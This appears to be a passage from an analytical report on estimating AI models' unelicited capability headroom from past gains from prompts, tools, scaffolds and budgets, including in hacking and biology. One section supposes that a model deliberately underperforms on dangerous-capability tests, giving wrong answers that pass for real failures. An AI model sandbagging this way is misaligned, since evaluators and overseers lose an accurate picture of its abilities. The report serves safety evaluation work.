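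w = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49/3) ≈ 0.36

estimate = 0.36 × 1.60 + 0.64 × 1.20 ≈ 1.35, or about 22-fold

The estimate is much closer to 16 than to 40, because three widely scattered cases say little about the domain's true average. With more cases and the same averages, it moves toward 40:

| Cases in the domain | Weight on the domain's own average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 18-fold |
| 3 | 0.36 | 22-fold |
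| 10 | 0.65 | 29-fold |
| 30 | 0.85 | 35-fold |

The result also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a handful of domains. With three cases, a τ of 0.1 gives 17-fold and a τ of 0.6 gives 30-fold. The observed spread of the domain averages is easily mistaken for τ, but it also includes the sampling error of each average. With three cases per domain and a true τ of 0.3, the observed spread would be about 0.5, and using it as τ would give 28-fold.

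The 22-fold average matters less for a release decision than the chance of a much larger gain. If the logarithms of the gains follow a normal distribution, the next gain in this domain has about a 19% chance of exceeding 100-fold. That chance would be 31% with no pooling and 15% with complete pooling. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 2.5-fold to 200-fold. Most of that width comes from variation within the domain, which pooling does not reduce. The true range is wider because the calculation treats σ, τ and the overall average as exact.

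Partial pooling limits how much an analyst can gain by picking a convenient class, because it pulls an extreme result from three cases toward the overall average. But the analyst still decides what goes into that average. If a different collection had an overall average of 8-fold and the same spreads, the three hacking cases would give an estimate of 14-fold. Pooling also doesn't correct an error shared by all the data. The Minnesota survey chose homes at random, whereas researchers are more likely to publish a technique that worked. If published gains are too high in every domain, the pooled estimate will be too high.

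### Causes that are missing from the record

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that forecasts from past cases may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Kahneman and Tversky describe a related error, in which an expert forecasts a company's revenue on the unstated assumption that there will be no war, depression or sabotage. A pooled estimate of headroom similarly relies on the assumption that the new model's gains will have the same kinds of causes as past gains. The distribution's tail allows for unusually large gains, but its width reflects only how much gains from known causes have varied.

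A model might deliberately underperform when a task looks like a test of dangerous abilities. Past measurements of the gains from better prompts, tools and scaffolds don't show how often this happens or how much ability it would hide. Evaluators can spot an open refusal and correct for it, but a deliberately wrong answer could pass for a real failure and stay in the score. The hidden ability might then appear all at once outside the test, without anyone inventing a new technique.

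A record with no known cases of underperformance offers little reassurance about a new model. If there were none among forty earlier models, a standard calculation puts the rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only if evaluators would have noticed any case and the new model is no more able or inclined to underperform than the old ones. Both conditions are doubtful for a more capable model.

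An analyst can instead add the possibility as a separate term. In the hacking example, the record alone implies about a 1.3% chance of a gain above 1,000-fold. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is holding back and, if it is, a 50% chance that its headroom exceeds 1,000-fold. The total is then 0.95 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.7%. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the added term, and the analyst cannot estimate either of its numbers from past gains. Estimating them would take other evidence, such as experiments that compare the model's performance on tasks that look like tests with its performance on equally hard tasks that do not.

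## Grouping gains by type of enhancement and task domain

Partial pooling requires groups, which an analyst can form by type of enhancement (prompts, tools, scaffolds) or by task domain (mathematics, programming, hacking). Both labels are easy to apply because almost every paper names its technique and its test. But the same technique can produce a very large gain on one test and none on another, even when both tests cover the same subject.

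### The founding dataset

Most estimates of this kind go back to the December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. They ran no experiments of their own, and for each technique they generally relied on a single paper. They sorted the techniques into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
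- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one to submit.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

The types overlap. An agent program, for instance, often generates several candidate answers as well.

In a short summary of the survey, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain on relevant benchmarks at 5 to 30. The one-time training compute was zero for prompts, about 0.001% of the original training compute for process supervision, and about 10% for Minerva, the model fine-tuned on scientific text. These figures leave out labour, which can be the larger expense. Process supervision needed human judgments on 800,000 reasoning steps, which took thousands of hours.

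The computation needed per answer varied more. Many techniques add none, but it can rise by a factor of 10 with chain-of-thought prompting, 80 with one agent program, and 200 with a verifier that rates 100 candidate answers. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more computation, so the type of an enhancement is partly a stand-in for how much computation it uses. An evaluator who has already allowed a generous computation budget has captured some of what scaffolds and solution choice can add.

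The table groups the survey's figures by enhancement and task. A value of 1 means no gain, and a dash means the survey has no figure.

| Enhancement | Type | Mathematics | Programming | Questions and reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Tool | >20 | – | >7 to >20 | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Tool | – | – | 13 | – |
| RETRO (text retrieval) | Tool | – | – | – | 1 to 43 |
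| Solved examples | Prompting | – | – | 2 | >26 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | up to 9 | – | 1.2 to 9 | >9 to >67 |
| LATS (agent that searches over actions) | Scaffolding | – | >10 | 400 | – |
| Verifier | Solution choice | >26 | – | – | – |
| Process supervision | Solution choice | 8 | – | – | – |
| AlphaCode's six techniques | Solution choice | – | 6 | – | – |
| Minerva's fine-tuning | Data | 5 to 1,700 | – | 5 | – |
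| Orca (answers from a larger model) | Data | – | – | 10 | – |
| Self-written puzzles | Data | – | >22 | – | – |
| InstructGPT (following instructions) | Data | – | – | >130 | 1 to >3,900 |

Scaffolds are badly under-represented among the measured gains. Davidson and colleagues describe several agent programs, including one that plans chemistry experiments and runs them through laboratory robots, but they could calculate a gain for only one of the programs, because a model without a scaffold usually can't attempt such tasks.

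### How much one enhancement varies

Minerva's gains have the widest spread within a single subject. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers that kept the mathematical notation ordinary data cleaning removes. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at 1,700 on MATH, a set of hard problems, and at 5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The gains differ by a factor of 340 even though the technique, model family and subject are the same.

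Part of that factor comes from the straight-line fit, but a cruder comparison avoids it. On MATH, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter model, so the gain was more than 67-fold. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the ordinary 540-billion-parameter model, so the gain was less than 9-fold. The two gains therefore differ by at least a factor of seven, though some of that gap may come from starting with models of different sizes.

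InstructGPT's gain varied even more across tasks. It was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on three other benchmarks that covered truthful answers and summaries, but there was no gain on many standard language benchmarks. RETRO, which looks up similar passages while predicting text, had a gain of 43 on Wikipedia articles and almost none on two of the other three text collections. Toolformer did no better at translation than a model without tools, even though it could use a translation system.

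In most of these cases, the match between technique and task explains the pattern of gains better than either does alone. A calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. Davidson and colleagues regard chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting as more general, but even chain of thought helped most with mathematics and letter-manipulation puzzles.

### Technique or subject

To find out whether technique or subject explains more of the spread, a statistician would split the logarithm of each gain into parts:

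log gain = overall average + effect of technique + effect of subject + effect of the match between them + error

Estimating these parts requires many techniques, each tested in many subjects. Only 21 of the table's 52 cells contain a gain, and only six of its 13 enhancements have figures in more than one column. Verifiers appear only under mathematics, so a large average gain for solution choice could be due to either the verifiers or the subject.

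Many of the filled cells in the table give only lower bounds. Toolformer's gain, for example, is "more than 20" in both mathematics and factual questions, so the table doesn't show which subject gained more. Researchers tend to test a technique where they expect it to work, so the gains missing from the empty cells are probably smaller on average than the recorded ones. Published failures, such as Toolformer's at translation, are rare.

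The survey therefore can't show which label is better, but it does show that even a group defined by both, such as "fine-tuning data, mathematics", can contain gains from 5 to 1,700. An analyst who pools by either label should allow for a wide spread within groups and include a term for the individual benchmark in the model.

Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments that use the same models and benchmarks chosen in advance. Two studies from 2026 come closer to that design. One varies the components of a scaffold on a fixed benchmark, and the other applies one technique to several subjects.

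### Taking a scaffold apart

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve the scaffold around GPT-5.4 over ten rounds. The first version gave the model only a command line. In each round, the agent read an analysis of the previous runs, edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks its edits would fix. The next round tested the prediction. The score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

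The researchers then ran an ablation, putting the new version of one component at a time into the original scaffold to isolate its contribution. The long-term memory held 12 lessons from earlier tasks. The new tool was a command line that displayed hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, made the agent check its work before finishing. The system prompt held 79 lines of general working rules. The table gives the change in percentage points from the original scaffold.

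| New component | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| All four | +7.3 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from memory, tools and middleware, and that the prompt alone does harm. The data are thin for such a firm ranking. On 89 tasks, a difference of 2.3 points is two tasks and 5.6 points is five. A score of 70% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, though the differences are somewhat more precise because every version ran on the same tasks. The rules in the prompt also relied on the other three components, so the result is little evidence of how a prompt written to work by itself would perform.

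The columns for medium and hard tasks are more useful for choosing a reference class. Tools were the best single component on medium tasks but tied for last on hard ones, where memory did best. The ranking of components can change within one benchmark, so an average gain for "tools" depends on the mix of tasks.

The scaffold's overall gain also shrank on a second programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where it raised the score from 75.2% to 75.6% on 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software projects. One reason for the difference is that the researchers had improved the scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2 and kept the version that scored best there, which probably inflates the 7.3-point gain. The gain also varied by model, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 with other reasoning settings to 10.1 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

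"Scaffold" may be too broad a class. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven programming scaffolds and divided each into seven subsystems, among them the main loop, the tools, the memory, the safety controls and the coordination of sub-agents. The smallest scaffold has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Yet the smallest scaffold's published scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although developers reported these scores themselves and used different models. The size of a scaffold is evidently a poor guide to its gain. A record that lists which subsystems changed would be more useful to a later analyst than one that only notes a new scaffold.

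### One technique in several subjects

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applied one technique in several subjects. The researchers worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct.

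The researchers compared each score with the score at the budget that published tests usually allow. Gains were much larger in mathematics and expert knowledge than in software and medicine, but they are hard to compare directly because the usual budgets differ. Tests of software agents already allow millions of tokens, so the experiment less than doubled their budget, whereas it multiplied the usual budget for medical questions by 625. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

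| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget to tested budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

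After the adjustment, TerminalBench is close to FrontierMath and far from SWE-Bench Pro, the other software benchmark. The adjusted figures are rough because they depend on the gain being spread evenly over the range, the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, and gains on the mathematics and expert questions differed widely between models. Even so, they show that a difference in starting budgets can easily be mistaken for a difference between subjects. Similarly, in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Those benchmarks show almost no gain when the budget is raised above its usual level.

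McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it is better to group tasks by whether a model can use extra computation productively, by searching, revising or checking its own work. A model writing code can run it, and a model attempting a hack finds out at once whether the attack worked, but a model answering a medical question gets no such signal. They tested the role of feedback directly on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't.

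The evidence for this grouping is stronger than the evidence for grouping by subject, but it is incomplete. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on three of the five benchmarks. HealthBench scores may also be flat for some other reason, such as the models lacking the necessary medical knowledge, the automatic grader being unable to recognise a better answer, or the scaffold being poorly suited to the task.

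### Budgets in hacking tests

Hacking is the dangerous domain with the most direct evidence about token budgets. Much of it comes from capture-the-flag tasks, where the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with Irregular, which runs its own private hacking tests, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so evaluators and attackers could both find these extra successes without much money.

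The gains are larger when expressed as task length. AISI measured task length by how long a person takes, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models in the analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An evaluator who tested only at the lower budget would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven, even if no new technique had appeared. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

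These results don't apply to every hacking test. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already succeed almost every time on the suite's longest tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Scores near 100% have almost no room to rise, so the measured gain from a larger budget could be near zero for these models even if it would help them a lot on harder tasks. Such a gain is a censored observation, not evidence that the true gain is small.

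Cybersecurity also contains more than one reference class. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the effect of spending on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with its effect on BOTS v1, where a model investigates security incidents as a defender. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though by different amounts for different models. The agent usually used the extra budget to explore longer and run more commands, which gave it more chances to recover from a mistake. On the defensive tasks, extra money and extra tool calls brought no meaningful improvement. Including these tasks in a pooled average would lower the estimated gain, so a developer worried about attacks could set too small a margin.

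Testing a model without fine-tuning can also underestimate its capability in this domain. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports results from training a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 on synthetic records of hacking attempts. The training raised the share of NYU CTF Bench tasks solved on the first attempt from 2.0% to 7.7%, and the share solved within two attempts from 3.0% to 9.6%. The first-attempt rate almost quadrupled, but it rose by less than six percentage points, and the starting model was small and weak at hacking. The result is better evidence about models that nobody has tuned for hacking than about the strongest models.

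### Drawing out ability or creating it

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes sorting methods by their effect on a model's behaviour rather than by technique name. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a finite budget. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation adds behaviours to it. This sense of elicitation is narrower than the usual one in safety testing.

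Their argument starts from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. The best possible result of such training is:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, R(y) is the reward for that response, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so it cannot raise a probability of zero and has little effect on one that is small enough.

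Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in 10,000 attempts, success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate from 0.01% to about 69%. A tester who had run the original model ten times would think training had created a new skill, although the model already had it. If the original rate had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to only about one in 45 million.

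Li and Liu distinguish four cases. In the first, the model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training makes it more consistent. In the second, the behaviour is rare but appears under repeated sampling, as in the exploit example. In the third, a barrier such as a long series of unlikely steps prevents ordinary sampling from reliably producing the behaviour. In the fourth, the model can't produce it without new information or tools.

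This scheme separates some gains that technique names group together. The Davidson survey classes both Orca and the self-written puzzles as data enhancements. The puzzle method trains a model on its own solutions after a computer has checked them, so it mostly reinforces what the model could already do. Orca learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may contain reasoning that the smaller model would almost never have produced. Davidson and colleagues note that a method like Orca's cannot improve the largest existing models, because it needs a better model to learn from. Orca's tenfold gain therefore belongs outside the reference class for a developer testing the strongest model available, although the label "data enhancement" does not show this.

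The scheme also suggests a test to run before release. An evaluator who can recognise success will find a rare behaviour by sampling often enough. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. In AlphaCode, for example, a small model that generated 1,000 times as many candidate programs per problem outperformed a model trained with about 100 times as much compute.

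This kind of search raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% with one long run to 60.6% with ten attempts, while the score on FrontierMath rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Apparently, a fresh attempt could easily solve many of the additional exam questions. On FrontierMath, the models gained more from working longer, which is closer to crossing a barrier. Repeated short attempts would therefore be a weak test for headroom on tasks like these.

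However, the scheme has serious problems as a replacement for technique names. The boundary depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of judging success and the budget. The one-in-10,000 exploit looks out of reach with 100 attempts but not with 100,000. Li and Liu accept this and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it. Few of the papers behind the existing record tested the original model with thousands of attempts, so an analyst would have to guess how to classify many past gains.

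Whether a method drew out a skill or created it also matters less to a developer setting a safety margin than to a scientist explaining a result, because the developer has to allow for any dangerous skill that outsiders can add cheaply after release. The scheme works best as an extra label, recorded where researchers have sampled the original model heavily. It can then help predict which gains an evaluator could have found in advance.

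### Standing in for dangerous domains

Most of the evidence on gains concerns mathematics, programming and general questions, because researchers test those subjects. A developer worried about hacking or biological weapons has to decide how far that evidence applies to them.

For offensive hacking, the inference from programming gains is fairly direct. Hacking and programming agents both write code, run commands, read the results and get quick feedback, so a better command-line tool or memory could help either. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, both in its own hacking tasks and in METR's software tasks. Hacking tests also provide enough direct evidence for an analyst to give it substantial weight and use programming gains as the broader group in partial pooling.

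Biology is a much weaker match. Neither the figures collected in the Davidson survey nor the 2026 budget experiments measure help with a biological weapon. HealthBench is the nearest test, but it covers conversations about health, so a lack of gain there is weak evidence about planning an experiment. AISI expects that extra computation may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Experiments with living material give feedback slowly, so an agent can't try a thousand versions in an afternoon as it can with code.

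McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a model with its best submission. On HealthBench, scores fell when they counted only the first or last submission, because models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. A user who can't check the answers could not reliably pick the good one, so an evaluator who knows the correct answers might record a gain from repeated attempts that the user could not obtain.

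Other parts of biology work may respond to enhancements more like programming does, because an agent could get quick feedback when it searches the literature, uses design software or writes code to analyse data. Davidson and colleagues also point out that developers could train verifiers to judge instructions for biological experiments, which would supply some of the missing feedback. A single average for biology would hide these differences, just as one for cybersecurity hides the difference between attack and defence.

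In METR's GPT-4 experiment, most of the improvement over the raw model came from OpenAI's own work, so easy gains may remain where a developer has done little such work. This is a reason to expect more room for improvement in dangerous domains than in commercial ones. Companies have put great effort into tools for programmers but have no commercial reason to build equally good ones for attackers. METR wants the safety margin to cover improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights, as well as the developer's own later work. These outsiders could be the first to optimise a model seriously for a dangerous task.

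The small model in *Cyber-Zero* fits this argument, but there is good reason to doubt that neglected domains always hold more headroom. General training may already have supplied most of the skill. Tuning a model heavily for programming also improves its hacking, even if the developer doesn't intend it to, and the newest models' near-perfect scores on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks suggest that little obvious headroom remains at that level of difficulty. A low score in a neglected domain can also reflect missing knowledge, which a better scaffold will not supply. And if progress depends on slow experiments, extra effort may bring smaller gains than it does in programming, even if no one has tried much so far.

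If neglect matters more than feedback or missing knowledge, a few weeks of competent tuning should raise scores on dangerous tasks more than the same effort would on programming tasks. If neglect matters less, the gain on dangerous tasks should be smaller than on programming tasks, except where a computer can check the answers. The published studies do not include this comparison for biology.

In the meantime, an analyst with no cases from biology can use the average for all domains, which was 16-fold in the invented pooling example. The spreads in that example, 0.7 within domains and 0.3 between them, give a spread of √(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.76, for a gain in a new domain. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 1.7-fold to 150-fold. This range holds only if biology differs from the recorded domains no more than they differ from one another. Since the recorded domains mostly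 offer quick feedback and much of biology does not, the developer has reason to widen the range and to run its own biology tests at several budgets before relying on gains from mathematics or code.

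## Grouping gains by model generation and prior tuning

Every gain in the Davidson survey, published in December 2023, comes from a model that developers have since replaced several times. Today's models are more capable, and their developers have already trained them to use tools, reason at length and check their work. An old gain is a poor guide to unelicited capability if that training already provides it. METR's March 2024 experiment helps distinguish the developer's gains from those of later elicitation, because OpenAI and then METR worked on the same base model.

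### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR drew its 195 tasks from 12 families of similar tasks. By weight, 61% of the test was question answering and reasoning, 36% was coding and computer systems, 2% was hacking and 1% was machine learning research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

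| Agent | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, with a worked example in the prompt | 5% | ±2 points |
| OpenAI's June 2023 release in the same scaffold | 30% | ±6 points |
| The June 2023 release in METR's best scaffold | 38% | ±6 points |

OpenAI's tuning added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work added much less, and the gain was not statistically significant. But if the errors in the last two scores are independent, the data are consistent with any gain from about zero to 16 points.

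Both gains may be overestimates because of how METR chose the tasks. It looked for tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of the tasks it tried. Differences between agents are largest on tasks that are neither impossible nor trivial. METR also spent little time on prompts for the raw model, which probably inflates the first gain further.

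METR may also have underestimated the gains, because it had only limited access to the model, left some techniques untried and included few tasks that resembled dangerous work. It also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and reused the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. More work on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap between the two models, which would have made the gains from elicitation look larger in comparison.

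These biases affect the sizes of the gains but probably not their order. A gain over a raw model and a gain over a well-tuned one belong in different reference classes. The average of METR's two gains, about 16 points, would be too low for a developer testing a raw model and too high for one testing a finished product. A record of past gains should therefore state what tuning the starting model had received and for which tasks. A model tuned heavily for programming may still be nearly untuned for planning a laboratory experiment.

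### Old prompts on newer models

If developers build the benefits of a technique into their models, the technique should add less with each generation. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested this with three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Khan used an elaborate prompt telling the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use common sense. On samples of 100 problems, the prompt added 7 points for GPT-4o mini, 9 for GPT-4o and none for GPT-5. It also added nothing for GPT-5 on the full set of 1,317 problems.

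The rules had stopped GPT-4o from reading unstated assumptions into a question, but they made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another that is one year old. Under the rules, GPT-5 took the first phone to be three years old instead of two. Khan's result shows that a prompt suited to one model can be useless or harmful on the next. Another prompt might still help GPT-5, since nobody had designed this one around GPT-5's mistakes.

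The pattern is less regular in programming. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 195 Python tasks. The table shows the change in the number of tasks solved compared with a plain prompt, averaged over three runs. The contrastive prompt contains examples of both correct and incorrect reasoning.

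| Older model → newer model | Solved examples | "Think step by step" | Contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | +10% → +3% | −1% → −2% | +8% → +9% |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | −6% → +2% | −3% → −1% | −5% → +6% |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | +11% → +12% | +10% → −4% | +7% → +12% |

Solved examples lost most of their value between the two GPT models, but the contrastive prompt did slightly better on the newer model in every family. Most of these differences amount to a handful of tasks. The Mistral comparison also mixes generation with size, because the newer model has 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. It does suggest that analysts should not assume gains decline at the same rate for every prompt and developer.

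### How a ceiling can look like shrinking headroom

A technique can appear to lose value simply because the benchmark has become too easy. A model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points, however much the technique helps it. Khan's results for an ordinary "think step by step" prompt show the effect:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
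| GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | 86.0% | 91.0% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o (100 problems) | 88.0% | 93.0% | 5.0 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 (1,317 problems) | 94.0% | 96.4% | 2.4 | 0.52 |

The gain halved between GPT-4o and GPT-5 when measured in points, but hardly changed in log-odds. The two smaller samples are too noisy to prove that the gain was constant, but they are not good evidence that this prompt had become less useful. The elaborate prompt, by contrast, has zero gain on GPT-5 in either unit.

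Gains from scaffolds can also differ between models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs, and tested the weaker models on four sets of questions about what people in a situation believe or want. In the 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model, average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.763, a gain of 0.275. Five of the strong models also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose accuracy started at 0.761. In the matched runs, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262 and Gemini gained 0.110.

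But Gemini started with fewer errors to fix. The scaffolds removed 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 46% of Gemini's, which is a much smaller difference. On BigToM, the one benchmark where both models started at about 0.50, Gemini gained slightly more (0.42 against 0.39). It lost 0.02 on a benchmark where it started at 0.98, and 0.04 on another where it started at 0.82. A ceiling can't explain the second loss, because 0.82 is well below the maximum, so some scaffolds must have disrupted answers that Gemini would otherwise have got right.

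Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between gains and initial errors, which they call a "headroom law". They use "headroom" for everything a model gets wrong, including questions it could never answer. Part of the correlation also follows from the arithmetic, because a low starting score increases both the number of errors and the measured gain.

Another problem with treating these gains as hidden ability is that ordinary code or fixed rules settled about 94% of the BigToM questions for GPT-5.4-mini in the runs that recorded how each answer was produced. That may be why both models scored similarly, and the scores are weak evidence of what either could do by itself. Safety evaluators still have to consider such gains, because an attacker could write the same code. But the gains depend on how easily someone can turn the task into rules, which is unusually easy for a benchmark with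 a repeated format.

Harder tasks are the best check for a ceiling. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on two difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The figures below cover the three Claude models, from least to most capable, and exclude runs affected by a software fault.

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier tasks | Same gap, harder tasks |
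|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

For Opus, the strongest model, the choice of scaffold hardly mattered on the easier tasks but moved the score from 56% to 84% on the harder ones. Some of that gap comes from tools, since the weakest scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool. The pattern doesn't hold for every developer, since the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones.

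### Commercial scaffolds and longer runs

Starace compared scaffolds of very different quality, but a developer that already has a competent scaffold needs to know how much a better one would add. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete with METR's general-purpose scaffolds and with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming products, which those companies had optimised for their own models.

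Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's own scaffolds. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more complex scaffold in 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

This fits METR's earlier finding that large gains are hard to get from a well-tuned model, but the products were at a disadvantage. Their makers designed them to work with a person who checks in, but METR ran them without one. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR thought small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, might bring moderate improvements. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though it doubted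 the tuned version would more than double the task length.

As models improve, some gains grow and others shrink. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually benefit less from splitting a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts. The benefit fell with release date on all five of their main benchmarks, although they tested only six models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models also kept improving at budgets where the two oldest had levelled off. Both changes occurred because newer models had become better at using a single long run.

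AISI found the same in hacking. When it measured models with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the task length they could handle grew about 60% faster from one release to the next. One of its tests, a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens, 60 times the budget in METR's GPT-4 experiment. METR's agents had levelled off at 500,000 tokens, but an analyst who applied that limit to current models would miss much of what they can do.

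The direction of change therefore depends on the technique. An older model's gain from being reminded to reason step by step, or from being given several short attempts, may overstate the gain still available in a newer model, while its gain from a longer run may understate it.

### The dispute over an overhang

Researchers sometimes call the unelicited capability of current models an overhang, and they disagree about its size. Those who think it is large argue that companies move to the next model before fully exploring the current one. When GPT-3 came out, most of its eventual uses were unknown, and people found them only by working with it for years. On this view, in three years people will again know much more about how to use today's models, so the lack of an obvious example of overhang today should not reassure anyone. If this is right, a danger threshold based on current scores could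 be too high.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that tests often allow AI systems far less labour than the people they are compared with. On PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce machine learning papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long. The shorter limit was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be less reasonable for models that can use the extra time.

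People who think the overhang is small, or at least not growing, reply that developers now do much of the elicitation themselves. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks, so it should already have brought out most of the easily reached ability on tasks like those in training. Very large inference budgets might show what the next generation will do 6 to 12 months early, but at a much higher cost. Many remaining failures also look like weak reasoning, for example when a model cannot fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code. And if an expert has to write detailed instructions for each task, some of the resulting performance is due to the expert.

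The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. A commercial user may ignore a gain that costs too much or needs an expert, but a safety evaluator can't if a well-funded attacker would pay for it. The two sides also disagree on a factual question that an experiment could address. A strong team could apply every technique known today to the best model from a year ago and measure how much of the gap to the current best model this closes. The older model had a large overhang at release if the techniques close most of the gap, whereas most recent progress came from the models themselves if they close little of it.

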